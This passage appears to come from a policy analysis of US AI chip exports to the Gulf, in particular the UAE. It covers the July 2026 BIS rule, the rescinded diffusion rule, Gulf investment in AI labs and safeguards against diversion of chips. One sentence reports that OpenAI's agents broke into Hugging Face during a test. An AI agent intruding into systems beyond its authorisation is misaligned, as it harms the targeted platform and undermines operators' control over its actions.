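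Much of the Gulf's appeal is that companies can open data centres there sooner, but a company that has agreed to slow down has less reason to accept a riskier host to save a few months. The effect would be smaller for inference, since customer demand may keep growing even if new models come more slowly. Slowing down would not necessarily mean giving up the lead, either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models that they would lose some speed too.

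### Altman's coalition and "democratic" AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued in the Washington Post for an American-led democratic coalition three months before Amodei's first essay. He called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described a strategic choice between a democratic and an authoritarian version (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He told Axios (2024) that neither the White House nor Congress was taking the matter seriously enough.

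The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists the four measures Altman proposed: stronger security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent commercial diplomacy and new models for setting global norms. In *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Altman (2024) wrote that the security measures were meant to keep the coalition ahead in current and future models. As part of commercial diplomacy, he asked for rules on which chips, training data and code could go into data centres abroad, and he acknowledged that some might be too sensitive to leave the United States. So he expected the coalition's infrastructure to spread across borders and did not restrict it to democracies.

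In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build AI infrastructure, and presented it as a way to spread democratic AI. The company gave three examples of what it meant by democratic AI: people are free to choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. Later that month it announced Stargate UAE as the programme's first partnership.

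This definition applies "democratic" to the technology and how people use it, so a closed autocracy can host democratic AI without contradiction. The argument has some merit, because the Gulf states will use AI in any case, and a resident of Abu Dhabi may well get franker answers from an American model than from a Chinese one, which has to follow Beijing's censorship rules. But the claim is much weaker for OpenAI's second example, which is about governments. Oracle's chairman has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. OpenAI can write usage rules for those agencies and cut off any it catches breaking them, but Emiratis have no court or newspaper that would expose the abuse.

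### Why hosts gain a say, and why America can't build alone

Amodei and Altman both run companies that need chips, power and capital. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue from outside the industry for a democratic coalition in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 8 June 2026, about a month before the UAE joined group A:5. Two of the three also wrote the Foreign Policy article against offshoring American AI. Their coalition would be a loose network of partners without a formal international body.

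Their first political argument is that hosts gain a say in how AI develops. A government can tax a data centre on its soil, inspect it, and require its operator to work with local firms and keep certain data in the country. A company that has already spent billions on the site can't walk away from such demands as easily as one that serves the country from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the countries where the leading developers are based first in setting the rules, but they expect hosts to have a substantial say too in which safety tests a model must pass, what values it contains and which uses are allowed. They also acknowledge that a host doesn't automatically control the models on its territory, and that those models fall behind without updates from their developer.

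If this is right, it matters who hosts the clusters, because each large one in the Gulf gives a monarchy a say in decisions that democracies would otherwise make. But allied democracies that host clusters would gain the same influence, and they would not always use it as Washington wishes. European governments already disagree with the United States about how to regulate AI, so Americans who want allies mainly for their electricity may also have to deal with their rules.

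The second argument, about accidents, draws on the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea, where officials suppressed dissent, set targets from the centre and were reluctant to report bad news. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the same habits to make powerful AI more dangerous under authoritarian control. They also argue that a close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead would reduce that pressure.

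This is a better argument against China developing frontier AI than against the UAE hosting it, because American companies would still train the models in Abu Dhabi and answer to American regulators. Secrecy could matter there in a narrower way, if the host discouraged an operator from disclosing a break-in or a failure at the site. Openness has not kept American laboratories free of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI and outside researchers published reports on it in August, the kind of correction that Soviet authorities prevented for years.

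Their third argument is that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Local opposition and some customers' need for nearby computing are obstacles, and so is the amount of power required. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will probably consume more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. If the United States kept its present share of about three-quarters, it would need about 75 gigawatts, 50% more than all the steady generating capacity it added between 2000 and 2023.

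The Gulf alone couldn't fill the gap. A constant 100 gigawatts is about 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than the 800 or so that the Gulf countries together generated in 2023. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would still work with the Gulf states, but warn against relying on them heavily. They would rather draw on Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's wind and cool climate, and Australia's sunshine, and use a financial model to show how such countries could attract more data centres. Allies also have industrial strengths that the Gulf lacks, such as Dutch and Japanese chip-making equipment and South Korean factories.

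Part of this argument depends on who counts as a democracy. The coalition's electricity output is well above China's only when Phillips-Robins and colleagues include India, which they call a democracy. V-Dem has for years classed India as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections fall short of being free and fair. A coalition that needs India for a lead that large is already choosing some members for their usefulness, and supporters of the Gulf states can ask why the same reasoning should not apply to those states.

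### Gulf money and Gulf soil

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken money from Abu Dhabi. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that the region had perhaps $100 billion or more in capital, and that it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without it. He conceded that the investment would probably enrich dictators and was not happy about that, but he thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from it.

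In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, co-led the round. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, is the UAE's national security adviser and also controls G42.

OpenAI's ties to the UAE go further, because it has accepted both Emirati investment and a site there. MGX invested in the company in October 2024 and became one of the first funders of Stargate, its American data-centre venture, in January 2025. OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate UAE.

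In the memo Amodei distinguished between the two. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because they would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain, which those governments could use to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He argued that a purely financial investment would not do this. The distinction is sound as far as physical control goes. A shareholder can't send police into a data centre in Indiana or copy the weights from its machines. MGX bought only part of the roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic that investors acquired in the February round. Gulf money that pays for clusters in the United States even serves the entente strategy, since it helps a democracy scale quickly.

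The distinction is weaker for influence. Frontier companies repeatedly need new capital, so an investor that may join the next round has some power over them without casting a vote. Amodei acknowledged this in the memo, where he worried that the largest sums might be hard to raise without other concessions. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without them and holding firm if investors asked.

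Abu Dhabi has little reason to separate its investment in American AI from its effort to host AI clusters. Sheikh Tahnoun backs both the fund that invests in American laboratories and the company that leads the campus. The UAE's agreement with Washington also links the two, since the UAE promised to invest in American data centres and obtained access to chips for its own. A single company can accept Emirati money without building in the UAE, but the American government has treated that money as part of what the UAE provides in exchange for the campus.

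Amodei's position on clusters has softened somewhat. In the July 2025 memo, he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. Six months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he advised caution about very large data centres in countries with weaker safeguards and mentioned some arguments for building them. His view may have changed because he thought further about competition with China, and the essay appeared before MGX's investment. But Anthropic was already looking for Gulf capital, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected his view.

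## The case that Gulf partners are allies and should host clusters

Amodei treats very large clusters in the Gulf as a risk that competition with China might justify. The Trump administration and the Emirati government see them as a benefit because they regard the United States and the UAE as allies. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, led the team that negotiated the May 2025 agreements and became their most combative defender. When the first chips reached the UAE a year later, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the country "a great American ally and a cherished partner of choice", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026).

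In *From Crude to Compute* (2025), a report for the Middle East Institute in Washington, senior fellow Mohammed Soliman argues for hosting AI clusters in the Gulf. The report recommends that the United States designate the Gulf monarchies "trusted AI allies" and speed up approval of exports to them. It acknowledges support from the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture-capital firm that invests in AI.

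### The choice of American technology

Soliman (2025), in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, calls the UAE and Saudi Arabia willing partners. He argues that they have shown a clear preference for American technology by working with American companies and investing in AI infrastructure in the United States. He expects them to become "backends of AI" for Asia and Africa, meaning places where American hardware runs services for people in those regions. In his view, the US would give this up if it judged such partners by whether they are democracies. The UAE Embassy in Washington posted the article on its website.

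The AI projects in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh rely on American companies. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes how the Abu Dhabi campus will use Nvidia's chips and Oracle's cloud services, while in Riyadh Nvidia and Qualcomm supply Humain's chips and Amazon supplies its cloud. Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador, said in May 2026: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." He tied this alignment with the United States to the UAE's decision to leave OPEC, the oil exporters' group, after nearly 60 years, and said the country's new club was built on AI and trusted partnerships.

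But the choice is less complete than Al Otaiba suggests. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that TAMM, an Emirati platform for government services, relies on Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a big-data platform. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* finds that many Gulf governments would still rather balance between Washington and Beijing than choose one. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute said in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* that the UAE reserves its highest tier of technology partnerships for Americans, while Chinese firms keep making attractive offers below that tier. The top tier is the relevant one for frontier clusters.

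It is also unclear how firmly the agreements commit the Gulf states to American technology. Sriram Krishnan, who negotiated them alongside Sacks, said they would help "lock in the American tech stack" in the region. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, a critique from May 2025, replies that a customer can often switch to another AI model by changing a few lines of code. Chips are harder to replace, but a data centre needs new ones every few years anyway. The Gulf states will therefore choose again with each generation of hardware, and they will probably keep choosing Nvidia as long as its chips are clearly the best.

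### Would China fill the gap?

Sacks's main argument is that if Washington refuses to partner with the Gulf states, it "will create a Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad (Fox Business, *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). He added that the Gulf states should be a "piggy bank" for American AI rather than Chinese AI, and that the agreements oblige them to invest at least as much in the United States as at home. *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025) reports that a month later he set a test for the policy, saying that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

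Some evidence suggests that refusals have this effect. The Carnegie Endowment found no general "dash to Beijing" for weapons, but the few Chinese arms deals in the Gulf have come where Washington explicitly ruled out a sale. Something similar may have happened in cloud computing. According to War on the Rocks, American rules added disclosures and reviews for foreign customers with large training jobs, and Huawei's data centres in Riyadh gave Saudi buyers a ready alternative.

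Whether China could do the same with frontier clusters depends on what it can ship. It has plenty to offer in telecoms and ordinary cloud services. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged as the newest battleground* (2026) lists Huawei's partnerships with the main telecoms operators of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, a new Alibaba data centre in Dubai, and $150 million from Tencent for Saudi cloud infrastructure. Fast Company's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025) notes that much of the equipment Gulf AI plans need also comes from Chinese factories. American chips therefore would not have cut all of the region's ties to China.

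China is less able to supply advanced AI chips. The White House itself said in June 2025 that Chinese chips were one to two years behind American ones. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had already written that China could not meet even its own demand, and ChinaTalk adds that every chip China sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for its own laboratories. The administration's example of a Chinese offer was a Huawei promise to give Malaysia's government chips worth $75 million over two years. That is 2,500 chips at around $30,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's older H100. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, concluded that the Gulf's real alternative to American chips was no chips, and that Washington was offering ten times what Huawei could conceivably sell there soon.

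A 100-megawatt data centre holds 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would take about 70,000 chips, and the full gigawatt about 350,000. A Chinese supplier would need more chips to do the same work because each of its chips is less powerful.

The estimates of Chinese supply date from 2025. Output has probably grown since then, and Chinese demand has grown too. In 2026 Beijing could perhaps have equipped a showcase site in the Gulf, leaving fewer chips for its own companies, but it does not look able to build an equivalent of Stargate UAE. The argument is stronger over the five years that Sacks had in mind, because China may by then have chips to spare. That would be a reason to keep the Gulf states interested with a steady supply of American hardware,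 but it does not by itself justify putting some of the world's largest clusters there now.

Another version of the argument concerns electricity rather than Huawei. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in ChinaTalk, thinks local opposition will stop Americans from building fast enough, so turning down the Gulf could let China reach superintelligence first. He supposed he would make these deals if he were president, but had "very little confidence in anyone's judgments here", including his own. *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues more firmly that the agreements add to the compute available to the United States. This is true only if American companies have chips that they can't power at home.

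### Counting racks

The most common objection in 2025 was that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China. Sacks thought this easy to prevent. He wrote that a modern AI server rack, unlike a diamond in a briefcase, is eight feet tall and weighs two tons, and that an auditor can visit the data centre and count the racks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, agreed that nobody was going to carry one off on a forklift. By March 2026 Sacks was calling the fears "bogus". He said Iran would not be bombing the UAE's data centres if they were serving China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*).

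A site like Stargate UAE, with a few enormous halls and well-known tenants, is easier to watch than hundreds of small resellers, and an auditor who knows how many racks should be there would notice if some were missing. But the processors, which are the valuable part of a rack, are small. ChinaTalk points out that someone can remove them within minutes and put blanks in their place, so the auditor has to look inside the racks. Auditors are also scarce. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, said in 2022 that the Commerce Department had two people for site visits in all of China.

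Weight alone does little to protect equipment, which can also go missing before it reaches the building where the auditor is counting. A week before Sacks's remark about Iran, the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others. Prosecutors allege that the three sent "massive quantities of servers" with controlled AI technology to China. The case does not involve the UAE, as far as Combs reports.

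Counting chips also can't detect remote access, because the chips stay in place when a Chinese company rents time on them in Abu Dhabi or a thief copies model weights over a network. ChinaTalk considers remote use far more likely than physical diversion. Iran's attacks don't settle whether such access is happening either, because the damaged data centres belonged to Amazon, and Iran had reason to hit an American company regardless of who else was renting computers nearby.

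Sacks never proposed to rely on counting alone. He also spoke of a security agreement and of "trust but verify", and told Fox Business that the deals contained extensive security requirements. Patel and colleagues likewise thought the dangers were real but manageable, and wanted tests of how well each site protects model weights. The claim they can defend, that inspection works as one of several safeguards, is more modest than the claim that a visitor can simply count.

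### Alliances with non-democracies

Sacks asked in July 2025, "Do we have to alienate everybody?", according to The National (2025). He said the United States already had a hostile country on one side of the Persian Gulf, meaning Iran, and that export controls were offending America's friends on the other.

Cold War history supports the view that autocracies can be dependable allies. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE* criticises Trump's approach on human-rights grounds, but it also cites the 1951 mutual defence agreement, under which the United States traded security for Saudi oil. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO in 1949.

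These precedents are weaker evidence about what to put on an ally's territory. Saudi Arabia joined the 1973 oil embargo against the United States 22 years after signing the defence agreement, and Aschenbrenner had that kind of dependence in mind. An ally can be worth having and still be the wrong place for something the United States can't do without. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took roughly this position in Fortune (2025). She wanted to draw the Gulf states "closer into the democratic orbit" without giving them unrestricted access to chips, and she feared that Washington would give up its controls for a quick trade deal.

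A case for partnership can also be made without appealing to shared values. Electricity and capital are both becoming scarce in AI, and the Gulf monarchies have a lot of each. They can't match the United States or China in designing chips or models, so they are trying to make themselves indispensable as financiers and hosts. They will build clusters regardless. If they build with American chips and American partners, Washington has some say over how the sites operate, and American companies gain customers across Asia and Africa. The Strategist's *Trump brings AI, not democracy, to the Middle East* (2025) argues that American foreign policy in general is shifting from seeking influence through shared ideology to seeking it through technology.

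This seems the most robust version of the case, because even a cynic can accept it. But a government that sides with the United States for advantage may reconsider if China catches up or another partner offers more. An American official who reasons this way should therefore set firm conditions early, while the Gulf states still can't get the best chips elsewhere.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

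The Commerce Department loosened its conditions considerably in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removed the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, the lists for concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and added it to A:5.

The main benefit of A:5 is a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). For approved buyers, it covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment.

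Separate rules apply to AI chips. BIS requires a licence for the most powerful ones only in certain destinations, including countries in group D:4. Removing the UAE from that group would have lifted the requirement for every ordinary buyer in the country, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a short list of recipients. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in its article on the rule, corrects press reports that described advanced hardware as simply licence-free for the UAE.

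| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No expiry date |
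| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Covers semiconductors and servers |
| Other companies | Licence needed | No | May ask BIS to add them to the list |

The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list. The exemption does not lift other controls, such as those on particular military uses and on blacklisted users. To join the list, a company applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

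The rule does not limit how many chips the listed recipients may buy. This is a large change for G42, which, according to Just Security, had asked for 100,000 chips a year and received permission in November 2025 for the equivalent of 35,000. Under the entry for government agencies, the Emirati armed forces can now buy the same chips without a licence. This deserves more attention than it has received, as most of the public argument has been about companies.

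G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their status if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, but BIS does not define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export-control specialists said they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously. It might mean no more than registering in an American state. It might also mean putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board, or selling a majority to American investors, which G42 has reportedly discussed in exploratory talks. G42 said only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements.

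A majority sale of G42 would give American regulators more authority over the company and its executives. The clusters would still be in the same country, so the sale would not address Aschenbrenner's fear of seizure. The UAE's losses would include prestige, since G42 is its evidence that a Gulf company can compete at the frontier of AI.

### The war with Iran as the official reason

In the rule, BIS justifies the upgrade by citing the UAE's record as a partner, including decades of joint work against Iran and its allied militias, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. BIS also praises the UAE's export-control system and notes that the bureau keeps an export control officer in the country.

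According to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, the UAE first lobbied Washington against starting the war and, after Iran's retaliation hit it hard, carried out dozens of air strikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then went directly to the White House to ask for the new status. One American official said the UAE's decision to fight showed it was a reliable ally.

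Fighting alongside the United States takes more sacrifice than pledging investment, so it deserves real weight as evidence of loyalty. Because Iran was already the UAE's enemy, though, fighting it is weak evidence of what Abu Dhabi would do if Washington asked it to give up something valuable in its relations with China. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, raised a related objection, telling the Journal that a good partner against Iran has not necessarily shown that it can keep a data centre secure.

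BIS also mentions Emirati investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". In 2025 ChinaTalk put the UAE's stock of foreign direct investment there at only $38 billion. The larger figure presumably includes shares, bonds and other holdings of Emirati funds. These holdings matter to American markets, but they are much easier to sell than a factory, so they tie the UAE less closely to the United States.

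### What Washington gave up

Just Security's analysis, published later in July, is the most detailed critique of the rule. Its main objection is that the rule weakens oversight. The Commerce Department had attached security and reporting requirements to earlier licences, and those requirements do not apply where no licence is needed. Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres disappeared for the same reason. Washington also has less information and legal authority to protect model weights there.

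This especially weakens the argument about inspection. Sacks had promised to trust but verify, and the rule removed one of the main legal means of verifying. BIS's November rule on remote access partly makes up for this, but it does not restore the site-by-site conditions that a licence can carry.

Just Security also questions what the United States received in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia, apart from the reported promise about G42's ownership. A defender could answer that the UAE had already earned its reward during the war and through its 2025 promise to cut AI ties with China. That is a fair reason for gratitude, but Washington still gave away a reward it could have exchanged for further commitments. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will now want the same treatment.

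The war has also weakened the practical case for building in the Gulf. Before it, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took around 22 months in the UAE, against two years in the United States. Just Security calculates that a data centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States if the war adds six months to construction, raises non-computing building costs by 10 per cent, and requires insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. It regards these assumptions as fairly conservative. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. The events that convinced the White House of Emirati loyalty also showed how exposed Gulf sites are, and those sites remain within Iran's range even if relations with Washington improve.

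### World Liberty Financial

A private transaction is also relevant to interpreting the rule. Four days before Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, had recently founded the company. In his financial disclosure for 2025, Trump reported $263 million from the sale of the stake, one of the largest items in his income.

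The White House denies any conflict of interest. At a House committee hearing in July, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, answered that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. He called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements.

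The public record does not show that the administration approved the chips in exchange for the investment. Sheikh Tahnoun had been lobbying for them since the Biden years, and the first large approval for G42 came ten months after the investment, a long delay if it was a bribe. The war also gave the administration a separate motive. But whether or not it changed the decision, the president had a conflict of interest, because he profited from a deal with the man whose company gained most from the rule. That makes the official reasons harder to trust.

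It also makes the policy less durable, which matters to anyone planning a campus to last decades. Just Security predicted that political scrutiny would intensify if Congress changed hands in November. Congress did change hands, and the Democrats take control three months before G42's authorisation runs out.

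## The case for deciding by workload and by safeguards

The July 2026 rule lets certain buyers in the UAE get advanced chips without a licence and leaves them largely free to choose what to run on them. OpenAI could use the same data hall in Abu Dhabi to answer students' questions or to train its next model. Brookings makes the choice of workload part of the decision by asking where each asset and workload can go, and under what conditions, rather than whether frontier clusters should ever go abroad.

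In its account, a foreign site faces four dangers. Spies or insiders can steal from it or sabotage it. Local law can compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host can apply political pressure once American companies depend on the site, and an enemy can attack it. How serious each danger is depends on who runs the site, what runs on it and how closely the host's aims match Washington's. Conditions reduce some dangers more than others. A contract can require guards and encryption, but no host can guarantee protection from Iranian missiles.

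Brookings has so far published only an outline of this approach and plans to develop the full framework in papers over the following nine months. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google builds data centres abroad.

### Three kinds of work

A site that serves ordinary users holds the weights of a model that is already on sale. A thief would save the cost of training it, but competitors may well overtake the model within a year. If the site went down, the company could send its customers' requests to other sites, provided they had spare capacity. Serving users is also the work that companies have the best commercial reason to do abroad.

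A training cluster holds more valuable assets: the weights of a model that nobody else has yet, and the data and methods used to train it. An interruption is also more disruptive, because the developer could resume from a saved copy only if it had another cluster of that size available.

Developers also use AI agents to write code and run experiments that improve the next model. This is technically inference, but Brookings groups it with training because it helps develop frontier AI. The agents may need access to a developer's unpublished code and results. A rule that kept only training at home would therefore not cover some of the most sensitive work, as Aschenbrenner saw.

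One large cluster can do all three, and its operator can switch between them by changing the software. Training now involves a lot of inference, because developers have a model attempt huge numbers of problems, grade its answers and train it on the results. A company could generate the attempts in Abu Dhabi and do the rest of the training in Texas, and a ban on training abroad would not obviously cover that.

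The design of a site can help a little to limit its workloads. Slow links between racks, or the dispersal that the UAE is reportedly considering, would hamper large training runs without disrupting service to users. But thousands of research agents can work separately, so neither measure would do much to prevent a site from running them. Limits on workloads therefore depend mostly on promises about use, which somebody has to check.

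### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration tried to write such limits into law in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some countries and companies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed "keeping frontier training at home" as one purpose of the rule.

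The rule divided countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies, including Finland, Canada, Japan and Taiwan, could have as many chips as they wanted. Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Buyers in all other countries, which made up the middle tier, could get chips in four ways. The limits below are measured in chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H100.

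| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700 chips per buyer per year | A signed statement, but no licence |
| Ordinary licence | 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an arrangement with Washington | BIS approves each sale |
| National validated end user, a company approved for one country | About 320,000 chips per company by 2027 | Strict security standards, and an arrangement between the two governments |
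| Universal validated end user, a company from the US or a close ally approved for many countries | 7 per cent of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25 per cent in all of them together | The same security standards; American companies keep at least half of their computing power in the US |

Chips that went to approved companies did not count towards the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The UAE could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips, as long as approved companies owned most of them.

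Even so, the rule would have constrained Stargate UAE. According to Just Security, the full one-gigawatt site needs about 350,000 Blackwell chips, each more powerful than an H100. G42 could not have owned them all under its limit. An American company could have, but only if it had at least about five million such chips worldwide, so that the site held no more than 7 per cent of its total. Alternatively, several companies could have shared the site.

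The rule also distinguished between workloads, according to its text in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Without special permission, approved companies could not train the most advanced closed models in middle-tier countries. They could serve users from there, and adapt an existing model using up to a quarter of its original training computation. They could store the weights of such models there only at secure sites owned or operated by a company from the US or an allied country. Microsoft could therefore have served a frontier model from its own site in Abu Dhabi, while G42 would have needed a licence to hold the weights and could have expected a refusal. The rule exempted models no more capable than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

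Approved companies also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was dropping the rule because it would have stifled American innovation. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), the administration was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Some of those countries had a fair grievance, since Poland and Portugal, both democracies and NATO members, were in the same tier as the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

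The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that its formal end also removed the licence requirement for exporting advanced model weights. Since nobody ever had to obey the rule, there is no evidence of whether its limits would have worked.

### What each condition can prevent

If an American company runs the site, the people who control the logins answer to American courts. This makes it harder for a local firm to copy model weights or quietly rent chips to a Chinese customer. CSIS cites a report that Pentagon contractors audit the G42 data centres that Microsoft operates. Under the companies' agreement, G42 reportedly may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and must ask before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. Microsoft could cut off its services if G42 broke these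 terms, but it could not keep the Emirati police out of the building. It might also hesitate to report G42, because it has invested $1.5 billion in the company and its president took a seat on the board.

**Customer checks** are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A company can't avoid it by spreading the work over linked sites.

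Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers and data centres must check who ultimately owns the direct customer or benefits from the work. If a data centre withholds this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

A host government that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These penalties are serious, but officials would have to be willing to impose them on an ally. The checks also do not address how the host itself uses the chips.

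**A limit on the share held abroad.** A company with 7 per cent of its computing power in one country can survive losing it, so the host has little leverage. To enforce the diffusion rule's limits, BIS would have checked chip counts that companies submitted twice a year, and it could have withdrawn approval from any company that exceeded the limits. A host can't break this condition by itself, because only the company can move its chips. But the limit protects the company better than it protects everyone else, because 7 per cent of a very large fleet is still a frontier cluster that the host could seize and use.

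One possible condition is that the most capable model weights stay out of these clusters. Nobody can steal a model from a site that has never held it, however the host behaves, whereas the safety of weights that do go abroad depends on technical protection. But outsiders would struggle to verify this condition, because a developer can send weights over a network and, from outside, running one model looks much like running another. The developer is also the party most likely to break the condition, since customers in Abu Dhabi will want the newest model too. Now that the diffusion rule is gone, the United States has no general licence requirement for sending model weights abroad.

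On-site inspectors can find missing chips and check that a site's security matches what its operator has reported. The diffusion rule required a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor and gave BIS access to records and facilities. National operators also had to show that they could prove their chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to secure servers nearby. A host can refuse to let inspectors in, but the refusal would be a warning, and Washington could respond by stopping further shipments. Inspectors are less useful against a sudden seizure, because it doesn't need to be hidden.

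G42 has its own set of controls, called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from the American and Emirati governments. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) reported that these controls would govern the chips Washington approved that November. G42 lists restricted access to buildings and systems, staff screening, constant monitoring and the separation of controlled equipment from the rest. It describes other measures only as plans, including continuous checks on each chip's location and cryptographic tracking of what the clusters compute. According to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, Helberg said the approach could be "unprecedented".

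The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt G42 data centre in late 2024, and its controls appeared to match normal American commercial practice. They doubted this was enough, because commercial security mainly protects privacy and stops criminals, whereas a frontier model may attract the intelligence services of a state such as China.

The planned tracking would go further and could give Washington good evidence that Chinese companies were not using the chips. It would protect much less well against the UAE itself. G42 runs the system, and the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so in a dispute with Washington the government could order the company to switch the monitoring off. American officials would notice the missing data, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

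It is also unclear what G42 would lose if it merely let its standards slip. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reported that the November 2025 approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but that officials did not disclose the details. Now that G42 needs no licence, the clearest remaining penalty is that BIS could decline to renew its licence-free status in April 2027.

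### Do conditions drive partners away?

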